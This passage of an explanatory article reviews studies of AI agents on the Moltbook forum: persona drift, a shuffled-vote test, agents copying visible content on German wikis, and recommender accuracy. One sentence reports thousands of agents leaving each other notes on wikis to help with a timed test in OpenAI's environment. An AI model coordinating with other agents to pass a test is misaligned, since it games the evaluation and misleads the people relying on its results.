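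A general trend could explain much of the fall in persona similarity. Feng and colleagues report that, among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of posts and comments to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. This measurement did not take votes into account. New agents often start by introducing themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles the agent's description of itself. Brach and colleagues found that the introductions forum was the second largest on the site, although far behind the general forum, which had 68% of all posts.

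Token minting may matter even more. Automated token commands made up about 57% of the posts in MoltNet and 96% of those on February 9. These commands are lines of code, so they resemble almost no persona. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts always score 0.345 for similarity to its persona and its minting commands score 0.10. If 36% of its later posts are commands, its average score falls to about 0.257, almost the same as the reported 0.256, even though its ordinary writing hasn't changed.

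There may not have been much resemblance to lose. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the personas of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.49. The average of 0.345 before the most upvoted post is lower than that, so these agents' posts were hardly following their personas to begin with. (The comparison is rough, because the random pairs included comments and a wider range of agents.)

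Every alternative explanation predicts the reported pattern, and MoltNet has no comparison group to rule any of them out. This does not prove that agents ignored their votes.

### Comparing real votes with shuffled votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, did use a comparison. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. In each block they picked out the 30% of posts with the highest vote scores and the 30% with the lowest, then checked whether the agent's next block moved towards the winners and away from the losers:

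net progress = change in distance from the losers − change in distance from the winners

If the distance from the losers grows by 0.10 and the distance from the winners grows by 0.04, net progress is +0.06. An agent that learns from its votes should have positive net progress on average.

The researchers also shuffled the vote scores among the posts in each block and repeated the calculation. The posts and their order stayed the same, so any general trend in an agent's writing affected both versions equally. The results from the real votes centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled results, for both meaning and wording. Agents' later posts were no closer to their own high-scoring posts than to their low-scoring ones.

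This is much better evidence than MoltNet's, but the test could miss a small effect. If several posts in a block have the same score, the choice of which count as "losers" is arbitrary. Blocks of ten also limit the test to agents with at least 20 posts, and Li, Li and Zhou found that the most prolific agents change their content least. Agents with five or six posts may respond more.

Researchers could find out whether votes change what agents post next by giving extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts on a private copy of the forum. They would then compare the agents that wrote those posts with agents whose posts got no extra upvotes. Because the choice was random, both groups would have the same mix of launch dates, instructions, models and earlier posts, so any later difference in posting rate or content would come from the votes. Muchnik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on people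 in 2013 and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues.

Without an experiment, the best comparison group would be agents that joined on the same day, had posted equally often, and wrote a similar post in the same forum that happened to win few votes. Researchers should compare posts per day rather than the share of posts made after the popular one, and they should leave out minting commands.

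Brach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. For comparison, training on a Reddit sample of the same size lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the fall was not specific to text by agents.

### Copying what is visible

Votes could still change what agents write even if authors never react to their own scores, because votes help determine which posts other agents see. Evidence that agents copy whatever is visible comes from small German wikis that had no voting. In June 2026, thousands of agents in OpenAI's test environment began leaving one another notes on these wikis to help with a timed test. The wikis recorded every edit, and *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used those records to reconstruct what each agent could see before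 it wrote.

Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the recent-edits list. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten of the last 100 edits was about eight times as likely to attract a new writer as a page with one. Among equally visible pages, the number of past authors mattered much less. Agents also built their usernames from parts of recent names, so certain words came into fashion. "Watcher" was common one day and "Scout" three days later.

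A simple simulation reproduced the spread of these name parts. Each newcomer copied parts from the last 30 names, with no preference for any part, and invented a new one 7% of the time. The most common part reached 477 names in the simulation and 432 on the wiki. This spread is an example of drift, and it shows that a style can spread widely among agents without winning any votes.

If Moltbook's agents copy in the same way, a post that stays near the top of the feed for two weeks could influence many others. The shuffled-vote test wouldn't detect this, because it measures how each author responds to votes on its own posts. Li, Li and Zhou checked whether agents' writing became more similar to posts they had commented on, and found no change compared with random posts from the same day. But agents also see many posts they don't comment on, and nobody has a record of those.

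### Voters with little taste of their own

How votes affect a forum also depends on whether its voters like different things. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested nine ways of predicting which new forums an agent would enter. Their data covered 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments. The methods learned from the first nine weeks of activity and made predictions for the tenth:

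| What the method uses | Agents with a correct forum among ten guesses |
|---|---|
| The order in which agents visited forums | 4.6% |
| Forums that share members | 4.5% |
| The network of agents and forums | 4.5% |
| The most popular forums | 4.4% |
| A learned taste profile for each agent | 3.1% |
| The activity of similar agents | 2.9% |
| A taste profile combined with post content | 2.8% |
| The content of the agent's own posts | 1.1% |
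| Random guesses | 0.0% |

The top four methods were statistically tied, so recommending the busiest forums to everyone worked about as well as any other method. Methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did worse, even for agents with over 100 recorded posts and comments. Guesses based on persona descriptions alone were correct for only 0.4% of agents, and adding the descriptions to other methods did not consistently improve the results. A description such as "crypto-native entity" did not reliably predict an interest in cryptocurrency forums.

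Li, Han and Zhang hypothesize that agents have weak individual tastes. They suggest several reasons: many agents may run on the same few models, their configuration files needn't specify any interests, and they start most sessions with little memory of what they read before. The researchers are right to call this a hypothesis, because their test excluded every forum that an agent had already used. An agent that returned to the philosophy forum every day would have a clear preference, but the test would cover only the other forums it visited. In MoltNet's data, 85.6% of agents took part in a single forum.

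If the hypothesis is right, votes will push a forum in one direction more easily, because fewer opposing tastes will cancel each other out. A personalised feed would protect variety if half the voters wanted philosophy and half wanted code, but not if they all preferred philosophy.

Agents with weak individual tastes may share a strong taste, or they may have hardly any taste and upvote whatever they happen to see, in which case the winners would depend on position and luck. Both kinds of voter would look the same in the recommender study. When the researchers weighted forums by karma, the popularity method's success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.4%, so agents tended to enter forums whose posts had won votes. They may have been drawn to upvoted content, or the weighting may have removed forums full of spam that nobody upvoted.

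The study also measured posting and commenting, not voting. An agent may post in the general forum because its instructions suggest it, yet still be selective about what it upvotes there. Outside researchers can't run the same test on votes because, as *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains, Moltbook's public data show each post's vote total but not which agents voted.
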